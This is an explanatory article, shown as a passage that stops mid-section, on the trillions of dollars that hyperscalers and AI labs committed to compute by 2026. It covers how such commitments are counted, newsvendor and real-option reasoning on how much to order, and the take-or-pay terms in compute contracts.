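# AI infrastructure commitments under uncertainty about AI progress

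## What have technology companies promised to spend on AI, and what do they not know?

AI infrastructure commitments are contracts in which technology companies promise to buy or rent the data centers, chips and electric power that artificial intelligence needs, often years before delivery. By the end of October 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta (which owns Facebook) and Oracle had together promised to spend more than $3 trillion, most of it on such contracts. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centers. They want compute, the computing power used to train AI models and then run them for users (which engineers call inference).

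A company that signs in 2026 for a building it will occupy in 2029 has to guess how capable AI will be by then and what customers will pay for it. If the guess is wrong, some contract terms protect the company, while others only move the loss to a landlord, a supplier or a lender. These commitments may also affect AI safety, because a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars whatever happens could be slower to hold back a model it thinks is dangerous. Whether it would be depends on contract details that the headline totals don't show.

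### Who pays whom

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop the most capable models. They rent most of their compute from hyperscalers and from smaller cloud firms, often called neoclouds, which have less money and weaker credit. Some labs, such as Google DeepMind, belong to a hyperscaler. Meta differs from the other four hyperscalers because it does not make its money mainly by selling cloud computing. Property developers build many of the data centers with money from banks and bond investors, and lease them to the cloud companies. Nvidia and Broadcom supply processors, while Micron, Samsung and a few others supply memory chips.

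OpenAI paid Microsoft about $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Microsoft has to cover servers, buildings and electricity from this cloud revenue before it makes a profit. Servers probably take the largest share. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said about 75% of that quarter's capital spending went to short-lived assets, chiefly processors, as reported by 陆 (2026) in *微软最新财报出炉*. That ratio covers the whole company for one quarter, so it gives only a rough idea of how Microsoft spends OpenAI's money. Chip makers spend part of what they receive on memory. Where Microsoft rents the building, some of the money goes to a developer, who owes much of it to lenders, and some goes to a power company.

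Microsoft has to order servers and sign leases well before OpenAI uses them. As Morgan Stanley's analysts explain in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*, suppliers and developers can then borrow against a hyperscaler's commitments, so capacity gets built before the hyperscaler has paid anything.

In a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives carried in July 2026, Chris Bryant points out that hyperscalers have multi-year contracts with labs to set against their own spending commitments, but would still have to pay suppliers and landlords if cheaper open models took the labs' customers and the labs stopped paying.

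### When a promise reaches the balance sheet

News reports describe three kinds of spending and often add them together. Capital expenditure is money a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later. An uncommenced lease is a signed lease on a facility that the landlord has not yet handed over.

Suppose a small cloud firm signs two contracts in January 2027. The first is to buy $60 million of servers for delivery in January 2028. The second is to pay $10 million a year for 15 years, starting in January 2028, to rent a data center that is still being built.

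The firm's balance sheet does not change on the day it signs. The firm reports a $60 million purchase commitment and $150 million of leases that have not yet started only in its footnotes.

In January 2028 the servers arrive and the firm pays for them. It removes the $60 million from the footnote, records it as an asset, and counts it as capital expenditure. Once the servers are ready for use, the firm starts to depreciate them over an assumed life of five years, which reduces profit by $12 million a year.

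The landlord hands over the building in the same month, and now the lease becomes a liability, with a matching asset. The firm does not record it at $150 million, though. It records the present value, the sum that would cover all the payments if it earned interest in the meantime. At 6 percent, with rent due at the end of each year, that is

$10 million × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) / 0.06 ≈ $97 million,

about a third less than the figure in the footnote.

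Discounting shrinks real leases in the same way. Microsoft reported $60.5 billion of future payments on one class of leases in its 2025 annual report and recorded them as a liability of $46.2 billion. Comparing footnote leases with balance-sheet debt therefore makes the footnote leases look too large. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting writer, made this objection to a *Wall Street Journal* chart that set $904 billion of leases that had not yet started beside recorded liabilities. She applied an illustrative 20 percent discount and got $723 billion. The arithmetic above supports the argument in MBI Deep Dives' *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns* that even this is probably too high, because many of the new leases start in 2028 or 2029 and run for 15 to 20 years, and the discount grows with time.

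Reported profit takes even longer to reflect the spending. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) found $132.0 billion of capital expenditure in Alphabet's accounts for the first nine months of 2026, but only $22.0 billion of depreciation. Another $145 billion of Alphabet's assets were still under construction or assembly, and companies do not depreciate assets at that stage.

### Sunk costs, fixed obligations and avoidable costs

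A company's decision to stop or continue depends on whether it can still avoid a cost, but accounting categories only show when the cost is reported.

If demand has disappointed by July 2028, the small cloud firm discussed earlier might bring in $15 million a year. Its yearly costs would be $28 million, made up of $10 million of rent, $12 million of depreciation, $5 million of electricity and $1 million of wages. It would book a loss of $13 million and have to decide whether to shut the data center.

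The firm has already spent the $60 million on servers. If it could resell them for $25 million, the other $35 million is a sunk cost, which no decision can recover. The rent is a fixed obligation, which the firm has not paid yet but owes whatever it decides. If the electricity contract is take-or-pay, the firm must pay for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. If that minimum costs $2 million, then $2 million of the electricity bill is also a fixed obligation. The remaining $3 million and the wages are avoidable costs.

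Closing therefore saves $4 million a year and brings in $25 million once, but gives up $15 million a year in revenue. Over the servers' remaining four and a half years, staying open would bring in about $50 million more than the costs it adds. That is more than the $25 million from the sale, so the firm should keep running at a loss.

Sunk costs and fixed obligations both drop out of that comparison. But sunk costs can influence a decision only if managers let them, out of pride or habit, while fixed obligations require cash every year. A firm with no other income may have to seek revenue to pay its rent, or go bankrupt.

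A single contract can also be partly fixed and partly avoidable. If the landlord would cancel the lease for $40 million, then $40 million of the obligation is fixed and the rest of the rent is avoidable. Alphabet's energy contracts carry substantial termination fees of this kind. Hood and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, have told investors that they can slow their spending if demand weakens, while memory suppliers insist on commitments of several years, usually with deposits or guarantees, as Bryant reports in Advisor Perspectives. A published total of "commitments" is therefore different from the total of fixed obligations, which nobody outside the companies can calculate from the published figure.

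### The $3 trillion, counted three ways

Three counts in 2026 came out near $3 trillion, and they do not measure the same thing.

In August, *The Wall Street Journal* found some $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at nine technology companies, about triple what they owed on existing leases and long-term borrowing. The same month, Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion of leases that had not yet started at five hyperscalers, and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at those five plus Nvidia and Broadcom. These came on top of some $770 billion of debts and leases already on the seven companies' balance sheets. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at the end of October Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion at the five hyperscalers alone, with $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders.

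One remaining mismatch is that the *Journal* counted $904 billion of leases at nine companies, while Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion at only five. Different cutoff dates probably explain a good part of the gap. According to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026), Meta's lease figure of $347 billion in July included $68 billion added that month, after the quarter closed, so a total as of 30 June would have excluded it.

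The third-quarter filings allow a check on Bloomberg's total. Sean took the figures below for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon from the companies' reports as of 30 September 2026. The row for Microsoft and Oracle is Bloomberg's rounded totals minus the figures for the other three, so it could be off by tens of billions.

| Billions of dollars | Purchase commitments | Uncommenced leases | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
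| Alphabet | 924 | 131 | 1,055 |
| Meta | 455 | 356 | 810 |
| Amazon | 254 | 165 | 419 |
| Microsoft and Oracle (remainder) | about 270 | about 650 | about 920 |
| Bloomberg's total | 1,900 | 1,300 | 3,200 |

The remainder is plausible. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started on 30 June, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier, according to BTW Media. If Microsoft's total was unchanged in September, Oracle's leases would come to roughly $320 billion. Microsoft gave no total for purchase commitments in its September report, so Bloomberg used the June figure, according to 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026).

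Adding the rows together is good enough for a check but not for much else, because the companies count their commitments differently. Where a price or quantity can vary, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay, while Meta and Amazon count the least. Alphabet also includes open purchase orders, while Amazon leaves out routine orders that it could generally cancel. Some of the money has little to do with AI, such as the consumer hardware in Meta's figure and the content licenses in Alphabet's and Amazon's.

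Some commitments are likely counted twice as well. Much of Meta's total is for cloud capacity that it will rent from other companies. If one of those companies is a hyperscaler with its own lease on the building that has not yet started, the sum includes that building twice. Morgan Stanley's count has the same problem when Nvidia orders memory for processors that a hyperscaler has already ordered from Nvidia. All three counts exclude the labs' own promises to the cloud companies, and including them would cause double counting on a larger scale.

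The figures above also exclude some conditional commitments. Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of further cloud capacity, or less if the provider finds another customer. Adding the full $14.7 billion gives the $825 billion that some news reports used for Meta.

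The speed at which these commitments have grown is harder to explain away than their size. Alphabet's commitments with more than a year to run were $72.5 billion for 2025, around $230 billion in March 2026, $707 billion in June and $802 billion in September. Meta's filing note *Commitments and Contingencies* put its non-cancelable contracts at $238 billion in March, and they had reached $455 billion by September.

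Not much of this is due immediately. Meta has to pay 37 percent of its non-cancelable contracts by the end of 2027. On a broader count, Amazon has committed about $650 billion, and MBI Deep Dives puts almost 60 percent of that after 2030. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and Alphabet has energy obligations until 2054. MBI Deep Dives reasonably considers this reassuring for shareholders, since the yearly payments look manageable for companies of this size. But the long dates make forecasting difficult, because nobody has a useful estimate of the demand for AI in 2040.

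Alphabet's near-term purchase commitments are already large, though, with $213 billion due within 12 months. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company still had $63 billion to $73 billion of capital expenditure to make in the fourth quarter, which puts its plan for all of 2026 at $195 billion to $205 billion. The commitments and the capital expenditure cover slightly different goods, but together they suggest that Alphabet has already committed to much of its 2027 spending.

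Capital expenditure at the same seven companies that Morgan Stanley examined has more than doubled, from about $243 billion at the end of 2024 to $574 billion through June 2026, according to *AI Credit*, by the credit rating agency KBRA. The market researcher TrendForce forecasts $957 billion for 2026 at nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Morgan Stanley's 2027 forecast for cloud companies worldwide is lower, at $1.2 trillion. Even a company's forecast of its own spending over the next three months can be wrong. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the September quarter but spent $45.2 billion, according to Bishop (2026), *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*.

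### Three things the signers do not know

Anyone who orders compute for 2029 is making several forecasts at once, whether or not they write them down.

One uncertainty is about capability. More compute has so far produced better models, but nobody knows how much the next tenfold increase will improve them, or whether it will improve skills that anyone needs. Economists would call the gain from extra compute its scaling returns.

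The companies also don't know how much revenue more capable models will bring in. A model that can do an accountant's work earns nothing until accounting firms trust it, connect it to their records and change how they work. Competition matters at least as much, because if several labs reach the same ability within a few months, they may have to cut prices until most of the benefit goes to customers.

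Finally, the companies don't know how fast today's hardware will become obsolete. A new processor that does the same work for half the cost lowers what owners of old ones can charge. Better algorithms have a more mixed effect. An algorithm that halves the compute for each task also runs on old chips, so every chip can now do twice as many tasks. The owner gains only if demand for those tasks more than doubles. If demand less than doubles, some chips sit idle or rents fall.

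AI capability, AI revenue and the value of existing servers can move separately because different things drive them. If capability stopped improving in 2028, revenue could still grow for years as businesses learned to use existing models. Chip makers would keep releasing better processors, since chip design and manufacturing do not depend on AI research, so servers from 2026 would be busy but worth less every year. Capability could also improve sharply while revenue barely changed, because of a price war or slow adoption. A company can therefore forecast capability correctly and still lose money because it misjudged revenue or how quickly its servers would lose value.

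In Axios, Todd Castagno, who helped write the Morgan Stanley analysis, compared AI spending to financing a car market before anyone has seen what a car can do, and asked, "how do we know what that car is worth in five years?"

Companies facing this sort of uncertainty often look for a hedge, a position that gains, or at least loses less, when their main business does badly. An umbrella maker who also owns an ice cream stand has a hedge against a dry summer. An order for compute might be a hedge for a lab that mainly fears running short while its rivals pull ahead. If the lab's worry is that AI will disappoint everyone, the order would increase its exposure to that risk.

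## Why do firms order computing power before they know what it will be worth?

Firms order early because their suppliers need years to add capacity. In October 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals, announced an extra factory for 3-nanometer chips and told investors on its earnings call that volume production there would start in the first half of 2028. If a cloud company notices in late 2027 that it is short of chips, it will be too late to get another factory built for 2028.

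Memory makers are selling even further ahead. By October 2026 the Korean company SK hynix had signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company had effectively sold everything through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation. Demand for its high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, was more than twice what it could supply. Samsung plans to put 60 to 70 percent of its future capacity into contracts of at least five years, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026).

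Shortages of smaller parts can also delay a server. Chip makers mount processors on layered boards called substrates. Wang (2026) reports in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, its rival AMD and the hyperscalers have reserved substrate capacity through 2028 and are already pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia has also announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, for capacity that will arrive in 2027 and 2028.

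The labs at the other end of the chain have to plan just as far ahead. Anthropic has signed for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, according to its IPO prospectus (Form S-1), as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

A late buyer can sometimes rent compute that already exists. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, which owned the processors. Such a deal can relieve one lab's shortage, but it doesn't add to the world's supply. If all buyers underestimate demand for 2028, most will stay short of compute until new factories open.

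### The cone of uncertainty

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the resulting problem at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $8 billion and $10 billion, and he did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. He called this range the "cone of uncertainty", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a newsletter account of the event. Data centers take one to two years to build, so Anthropic had to decide then how much compute to buy for 2027. It would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little and could go bankrupt if it bought too much.

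Dario Amodei expected AI as able as "a country of geniuses" within one to three years. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel objected that someone who believes that should surely buy all the available compute.

Amodei replied that capability was easier to forecast than revenue, which might follow the technology by one year, two, or conceivably five. If Anthropic assumed that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, it would expect $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and might order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. Misjudging the growth by one year would be enough to ruin it, as would growing fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

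The $800 billion example overstates the danger because it assumes a lab spends $1 trillion on compute to earn $1 trillion, which leaves no profit margin. If each dollar of compute supported $2 of revenue, the lab would order only $500 billion of compute to earn $1 trillion, and could comfortably pay for it with revenue of $800 billion.

The one-year error is still a problem after this correction. If growth is tenfold but arrives a year late, revenue is $100 billion when the $500 billion bill comes due. More generally, if revenue grows by a factor of *g* each year and each dollar of compute supports *m* dollars of revenue, a lab whose growth comes a year late can pay a share *m*/*g* of its compute bill. With *m* at 2, that is a fifth of the bill at tenfold growth, two fifths at fivefold growth, and all of it if revenue doubles each year. Amodei's warning therefore applies mainly to companies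 that are growing very fast and order compute as if that growth will continue.

It also assumes that nobody will lend the lab the difference. A lab that is only a year late will earn its $1 trillion the following year, and a lender who knew this would gladly lend. But during the bad year, lenders would struggle to tell a delay from a permanent shortfall, and few could raise $400 billion for a borrower in that position.

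*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. Its third-quarter intake equals $67 billion a year, already above the top of Amodei's range. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, had reached $900.9 billion by November, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September.

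If revenue stopped growing tomorrow, Anthropic could probably pay for the next year out of revenue and cash, so a one-year error would no longer make the company fail, though a longer one might. The company expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall due by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year from October 2027. If revenue stayed at $67 billion, it would fall short of those payments by about $50 billion a year, before any other expenses.

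### How much to order

Economists' standard model of a buyer who must order before knowing demand is the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who buys papers in the morning and cannot return unsold ones at night.

Call the loss from being one unit short *Cu*, for the cost of underordering, and the loss from one unit left unused *Co*, for the cost of overordering. Suppose the seller has ordered *Q* papers and is considering one more. With probability *F*(*Q*), demand is no higher than *Q*, and the extra paper loses *Co*. With probability 1 − *F*(*Q*), somebody wants it, and the seller avoids a loss of *Cu*. The extra paper is worth buying as long as

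(1 − *F*(*Q*)) × *Cu* > *F*(*Q*) × *Co*.

The seller should keep adding papers until the two sides are equal, which happens when

*F*(*Q*) = *Cu* / (*Cu* + *Co*).

So the best order is the quantity that has a probability of *Cu*/(*Cu* + *Co*) of covering demand. If a shortage and a surplus cause equal losses, the seller should order the median demand. The average forecast alone isn't enough to determine the best order, since two sellers with the same forecast should order differently if their losses differ.

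Suppose every revenue figure in Amodei's cone, from $20 billion to $50 billion, is equally likely, and each dollar of compute supports $2 of revenue. That ratio is close to Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026, when it had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, by Forlini's figures. A lab that is short by $1 of compute misses $2 of revenue but saves the dollar, so *Cu* is $1. A dollar of idle compute earns nothing, so *Co* is also $1. Because the two are equal, the lab should order for the middle of the range, $35 billion of revenue, which takes $17.5 billion of compute.

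| Relative losses | Chance that demand stays within the order | Revenue the lab orders for | Compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused unit costs three times as much | 25% | $27.5 billion | $13.75 billion |
| Equal | 50% | $35 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Missing unit costs three times as much | 75% | $42.5 billion | $21.25 billion |

If a lab buys more compute than it can use, it can lose more than it spent on the excess if paying for it forces the lab to sell shares cheaply or dismiss researchers. Buying too little can also cost the lab more than the immediate lost profit if customers it can't serve go to a rival and stay there.

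In the simplest case, with no such extra losses, *Cu* is *m* − 1 and *Co* is 1, so the target probability is (*m* − 1)/*m*, which is the profit margin on compute. A lab that earns $4 per dollar of compute has a margin of 75 percent, so it should order enough to meet demand three times out of four.

Nobody can read *m* directly from a set of accounts, because it depends on which costs are counted. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Dividing revenue by the serving cost alone gives almost $7 per dollar spent, and the lab in the example would then order about $45.6 billion of computing power. Dividing by both costs gives about $1.35, and the order falls to $27.8 billion. The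 second quarter's ratio was higher because revenue more than doubled from the first. The serving cost is probably the better measure for next month's customers, who will use a model that Anthropic has already trained, but it is a poor one for customers in 2028, who will want a model that Anthropic has not trained yet.

Labs can also soften both kinds of loss. A lab that runs short can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute elsewhere, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. If compute that costs $1 in advance costs $1.50 late, each unit of shortage costs 50 cents, which lowers the target probability to one third and the order to $30 billion. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX presumably made sense on similar terms, though a lab cannot count on finding a seller.

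Researchers can use spare compute to train models. As Amodei told Patel, low demand leaves a lab with more compute for research and less profit, while high demand leaves less compute for research. If a dollar of spare compute is worth 60 cents in research, *Co* is 40 cents, and with *Cu* still at $1 the lab should order for about $41.4 billion. A lab can still order too much, though. Amodei believes each extra dollar of training compute improves a model less than the one before, and better research doesn't bring in money to pay the rent in the year it is due.

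At the DealBook Summit, Amodei also said that Anthropic wanted "to buy enough that we're confident even in the 10th percentile scenario". EconoTimes interprets the remark as a rule about solvency. This fits Amodei's comment that margins determine the size of the buffer better than the other possible reading, that Anthropic orders only what it would need in a bad year. In the example, the 10th percentile of revenue is $23 billion, and ordering only enough compute to serve that amount makes sense only if an unused unit costs nine times as much as a missing one. Leaving other costs aside, however, $23 billion of revenue could pay for $23 billion of compute, which could serve $46 billion of revenue at $2 of revenue per dollar of compute. A lab with a good margin can therefore order enough for a very good year and still plan to survive a bad one.

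A lab that ordered enough computing power for $23 billion of revenue would have fallen far short of demand like Anthropic's in 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the calendar year is on course for around $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. A low order could still have been a sensible bet in December 2025, but the outcome shows how quickly *Cu* adds up when demand is at the top of the range.

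### What waiting is worth

Even the best order in the example is too large or too small in most years. If ordering too much and ordering too little each lose $1 per unit, a lab that orders for $35 billion of revenue loses $3.75 billion on average compared with a lab that knew demand beforehand. Being able to wait until demand was known before ordering would therefore be worth an average of $3.75 billion.

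Economists call the freedom to wait a real option, and it can make investing now a mistake even when the investment looks profitable. Suppose a company can build a data center for $100 million. The center will be worth $180 million if demand is strong and $40 million if demand is weak. The two are equally likely, and the company will learn which is true within a year. Ordering now gains $10 million on average. Waiting gains more if the center can open as soon as the company orders it, because the company then builds only when demand is strong. It gains $80 million half the time, or $40 million on average.

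Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out how large this effect is in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986). They found that for quite ordinary assumptions a firm should wait until a project is worth about twice what it costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a textbook on the idea, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their basic model, a project costs *I*, its value drifts up and down at random, and the firm should invest once the value reaches

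*V\** = *I* × *β* / (*β* − 1), where

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √[ ((*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½)² + 2*r*/*σ*² ].

Here *r* is the interest rate, *σ* measures how much the project's value swings in a year, and *δ* is the share of that value the firm gives up for each year it waits. With *r* and *δ* at 4 percent and *σ* at 20 percent, *β* is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If *σ* doubles to 40 percent, which is not extreme for AI, the threshold rises to 3.7 times the cost. These thresholds imply that almost no firm should be ordering data centers for 2029.

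But *δ* is unlikely to be 4 percent in a market that grows several times over in a year. If a year's delay removes 30 percent of the project's value because customers sign with someone else, the firm should invest once the project is worth only 1.3 times its cost, even with *σ* at 40 percent. The case for waiting depends mostly on how much a late company loses, which rivals and construction times both affect.

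Rivals can make waiting less valuable, but the basic model assumes that nobody else can take the firm's opportunity. Suppose that in the data center example, a competitor might win the customers during the year of waiting. Waiting is then worth $40 million times the chance that the customers are still available, so the company should still wait unless it thinks the competitor is more than 75 percent likely to win them first.

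Competitors can reason the same way, so each firm hurries. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, analyzes this race. Two firms can adopt a technology that gets cheaper every year, so both would prefer to wait, but the first to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. If both plan to adopt in 2030, either one gains by moving to 2029, and then the other gains by moving to 2028. They keep choosing earlier dates until going first is no better than going second, and by then the race has eliminated the benefit of waiting. *Option Exercise Games* (2002), by Steven Grenadier, finds that in markets with many firms, competition rapidly erodes the value of waiting, so firms end up investing when a project barely breaks even.

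In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms race to adopt a technology only if going first brings a large advantage. When the advantage is small, both firms can wait and adopt late together. It isn't obvious which case applies to AI labs. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports, and in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. Customers who leave a lab that runs short of compute can return when it has more, which weakens the case for hurrying. Their freedom to leave also makes idle capacity more likely. If labs are hurrying because they expect customers to be loyal, Anthropic's contracts offer little support for that expectation.

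Construction time adds a separate reason to order early. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in *Investment Lags* (1996) that when projects take a long time to build, more uncertainty can lead a firm to invest sooner. The usual result is that uncertainty delays investment, and economists took some time to notice the reversal because in most models a project starts earning as soon as the firm pays for it.

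If the $100 million data center takes a year to build, a company that orders now will open it just as a boom begins, while one that waits for the news will miss the boom's first year, which is worth $70 million of the $180 million. With this delay, waiting gains only $5 million on average, so ordering immediately is better.

Now suppose the forecast becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same. The center is worth $240 million if demand is strong, with $90 million of that coming in the first year. If demand is weak, it is worth minus $20 million, because power and upkeep cost more than the center earns. If the company can sell the center for $40 million instead of running it at a loss, the extra uncertainty only improves its prospects.

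| Data center costing $100 million | Average gain from ordering now | Average gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Opens at once | $10 million | $40 million |
| Takes a year to build | $10 million | $5 million |
| Takes a year, more uncertain demand, can be sold for $40 million | $40 million | $25 million |
| Takes a year, more uncertain demand, no way out | $10 million | $25 million |

The last two rows differ only in whether the company can get out of its commitment, and that determines whether it should order or wait. Bar-Ilan and Strange assume that a firm can abandon its project when things go badly, so long lead times are a good reason for a hyperscaler to order early if it can resell or cancel. They are a much weaker reason for a lab that must pay for its compute whether or not it uses it. How many labs are in that position depends on their contracts.

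Some firms commit early only to the slow part of a project. 권 and 박 report that SK hynix is building the shells of its new factories earlier than planned but, to deal with a possible glut, will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand appears. An empty shell costs far less than a full factory, and having one ready removes much of the delay if demand turns out to be strong.

### Is ordering too little the greater risk?

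Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the higher risk for Meta. Both had investors to reassure about rising costs, so their confidence alone is weak evidence that they are right.

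In newsvendor terms, Pichai and Zuckerberg believe that *Cu*, the cost of ordering one unit too few, is larger than *Co*, the cost of ordering one too many. If so, they should order more than the median forecast and expect to have spare capacity more often than not. They should stop ordering when the expected loss from one more unit equals the expected gain. A company that still considers underinvesting the greater risk therefore hasn't ordered enough, or can't get more. Memory customers asking SK hynix for twice what it can make may well be unable to get more.

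For *Cu* to be large, a shortage has to cost more than the profit on a few missed sales. This is plausible for Alphabet, because people who get used to another company's chatbot may stop using Google Search, which earned Alphabet its money long before it sold much AI. Meta has no comparable cloud business to lose, so it has to believe that a late start would lose it users or advertising for years. Neither company can rely on buying compute at the last minute.

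*Co* is small only if surplus capacity keeps most of its value. Pichai said that Alphabet could use it across its other businesses, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta could slow its later orders until its needs catch up. If so, a server with a five-year life that sits idle for its first year would lose perhaps 25 cents on the dollar, counting a year's aging and interest. With *Co* at 25 cents and *Cu* at $1, the target probability rises to 80 percent, and the firm in the example would order for $44 billion instead of $35 billion.

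But a firm can grow into a surplus only if demand grows, and that is uncertain. If demand for AI disappoints for several years, the servers will be obsolete before anyone needs them. Other companies will face the same weak demand, so they won't want to rent the surplus. *Co* also rises with the size of the order. Alphabet could probably have found other work for a few billion dollars of idle servers in 2024, when its capital expenditure was about $52 billion. It would struggle to do the same with a large share of the roughly $200 billion it plans to spend in 2026. Pichai's claim could therefore have been right in 2024 and wrong two years later, even with the same forecast.

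A lab also risks running out of money if revenue is low, a risk that a rich hyperscaler can mostly ignore. Suppose two firms each face possible revenue of $20 billion to $50 billion, need $1 of compute for every $2 of revenue, and have $5 billion a year of other costs. A hyperscaler with large profits elsewhere orders enough compute for $35 billion of revenue, as before. A lab with no other income and no savings can safely order only enough for $30 billion. Its compute then costs $15 billion, so even the lowest possible revenue, $20 billion, covers all its costs.

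Now suppose the lab's owners would lose a business worth $100 billion if it went bankrupt. Each additional $1 billion of compute beyond $30 billion raises the chance of bankruptcy by about 3.3 percentage points, an expected loss of $3.3 billion, but can earn at most $1 billion. The lab should therefore stop at $30 billion, ordering less than the hyperscaler even though they agree about the future of AI.

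A fairly small cash reserve removes the difference. With $2.5 billion in reserve, the lab in the example could order $35 billion of computing power with no risk of bankruptcy. Backing from a stronger company has a similar effect. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, Broadcom supports $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that investors agreed to lend for some of Anthropic's processors, which lowered the interest rate on most of the debt. This may be part of why Anthropic could be cautious in February 2026 and have $900.9 billion of obligations by November. By then it had more revenue to base forecasts on and far more money to cover losses if those forecasts were wrong.

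The risk of bankruptcy does not make every lab careful. If the business in the example were worth less than $10 billion to its owners, the threat of losing it would no longer stop them at $30 billion. Lenders and landlords would also bear part of any loss, while the owners would keep the gains. A lab that has fallen behind could therefore rationally order more than a healthy one. Amodei explained some competitors' orders differently. Without naming the companies, he said they seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026) says he was probably referring to OpenAI. OpenAI had announced deals for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025, while Anthropic reportedly planned at least ten that year.

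Amodei and Patel never settled what happens to a careful lab whose rivals are not careful. Amodei doubted that buying $1 trillion of compute a year would gain a lab much more than buying $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain", but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. If Patel is right, ordering too little can also destroy a lab, so the fear of bankruptcy is no longer a reason to order less. If Amodei is right, a lab can survive being second for a while, provided it still has the money to buy compute when an overcommitted rival has to give some up.

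## How far can AI labs cut or cancel what they have signed?

Anthropic cannot cancel most of the $900.9 billion it had committed by November 2026, and it can use most of its known exit rights only if a supplier fails. Its contract with SpaceX is the only large one it can clearly leave because of disappointing demand, and SpaceX can leave on the same terms. OpenAI has dropped bigger plans than Anthropic has, but most of them had not become binding contracts.

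### What each clause protects against

Long-term compute contracts usually set a take-or-pay minimum, which a lab owes even if it overestimated demand. Suppose a lab agrees to spend at least $100 million a year with a cloud company for three years. If it uses only $60 million of compute in one year, it also owes a shortfall payment of $40 million, which lawyers call a true-up. In return for accepting the minimum, the lab gets reserved capacity, usually at a lower price, which helps if demand exceeds its forecast.

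A lab also has more flexibility if the minimum applies to the whole contract rather than to each year. If the minimum is $300 million over three years, the lab can spend $60 million in the first year, $100 million in the second and $140 million in the third without owing anything extra. That would help a lab whose growth comes a year late, as in Amodei's example. If the minimum is $100 million each year, the lab has to pay the $40 million shortfall from the first year and gets no credit for the extra $40 million it spends in the third.

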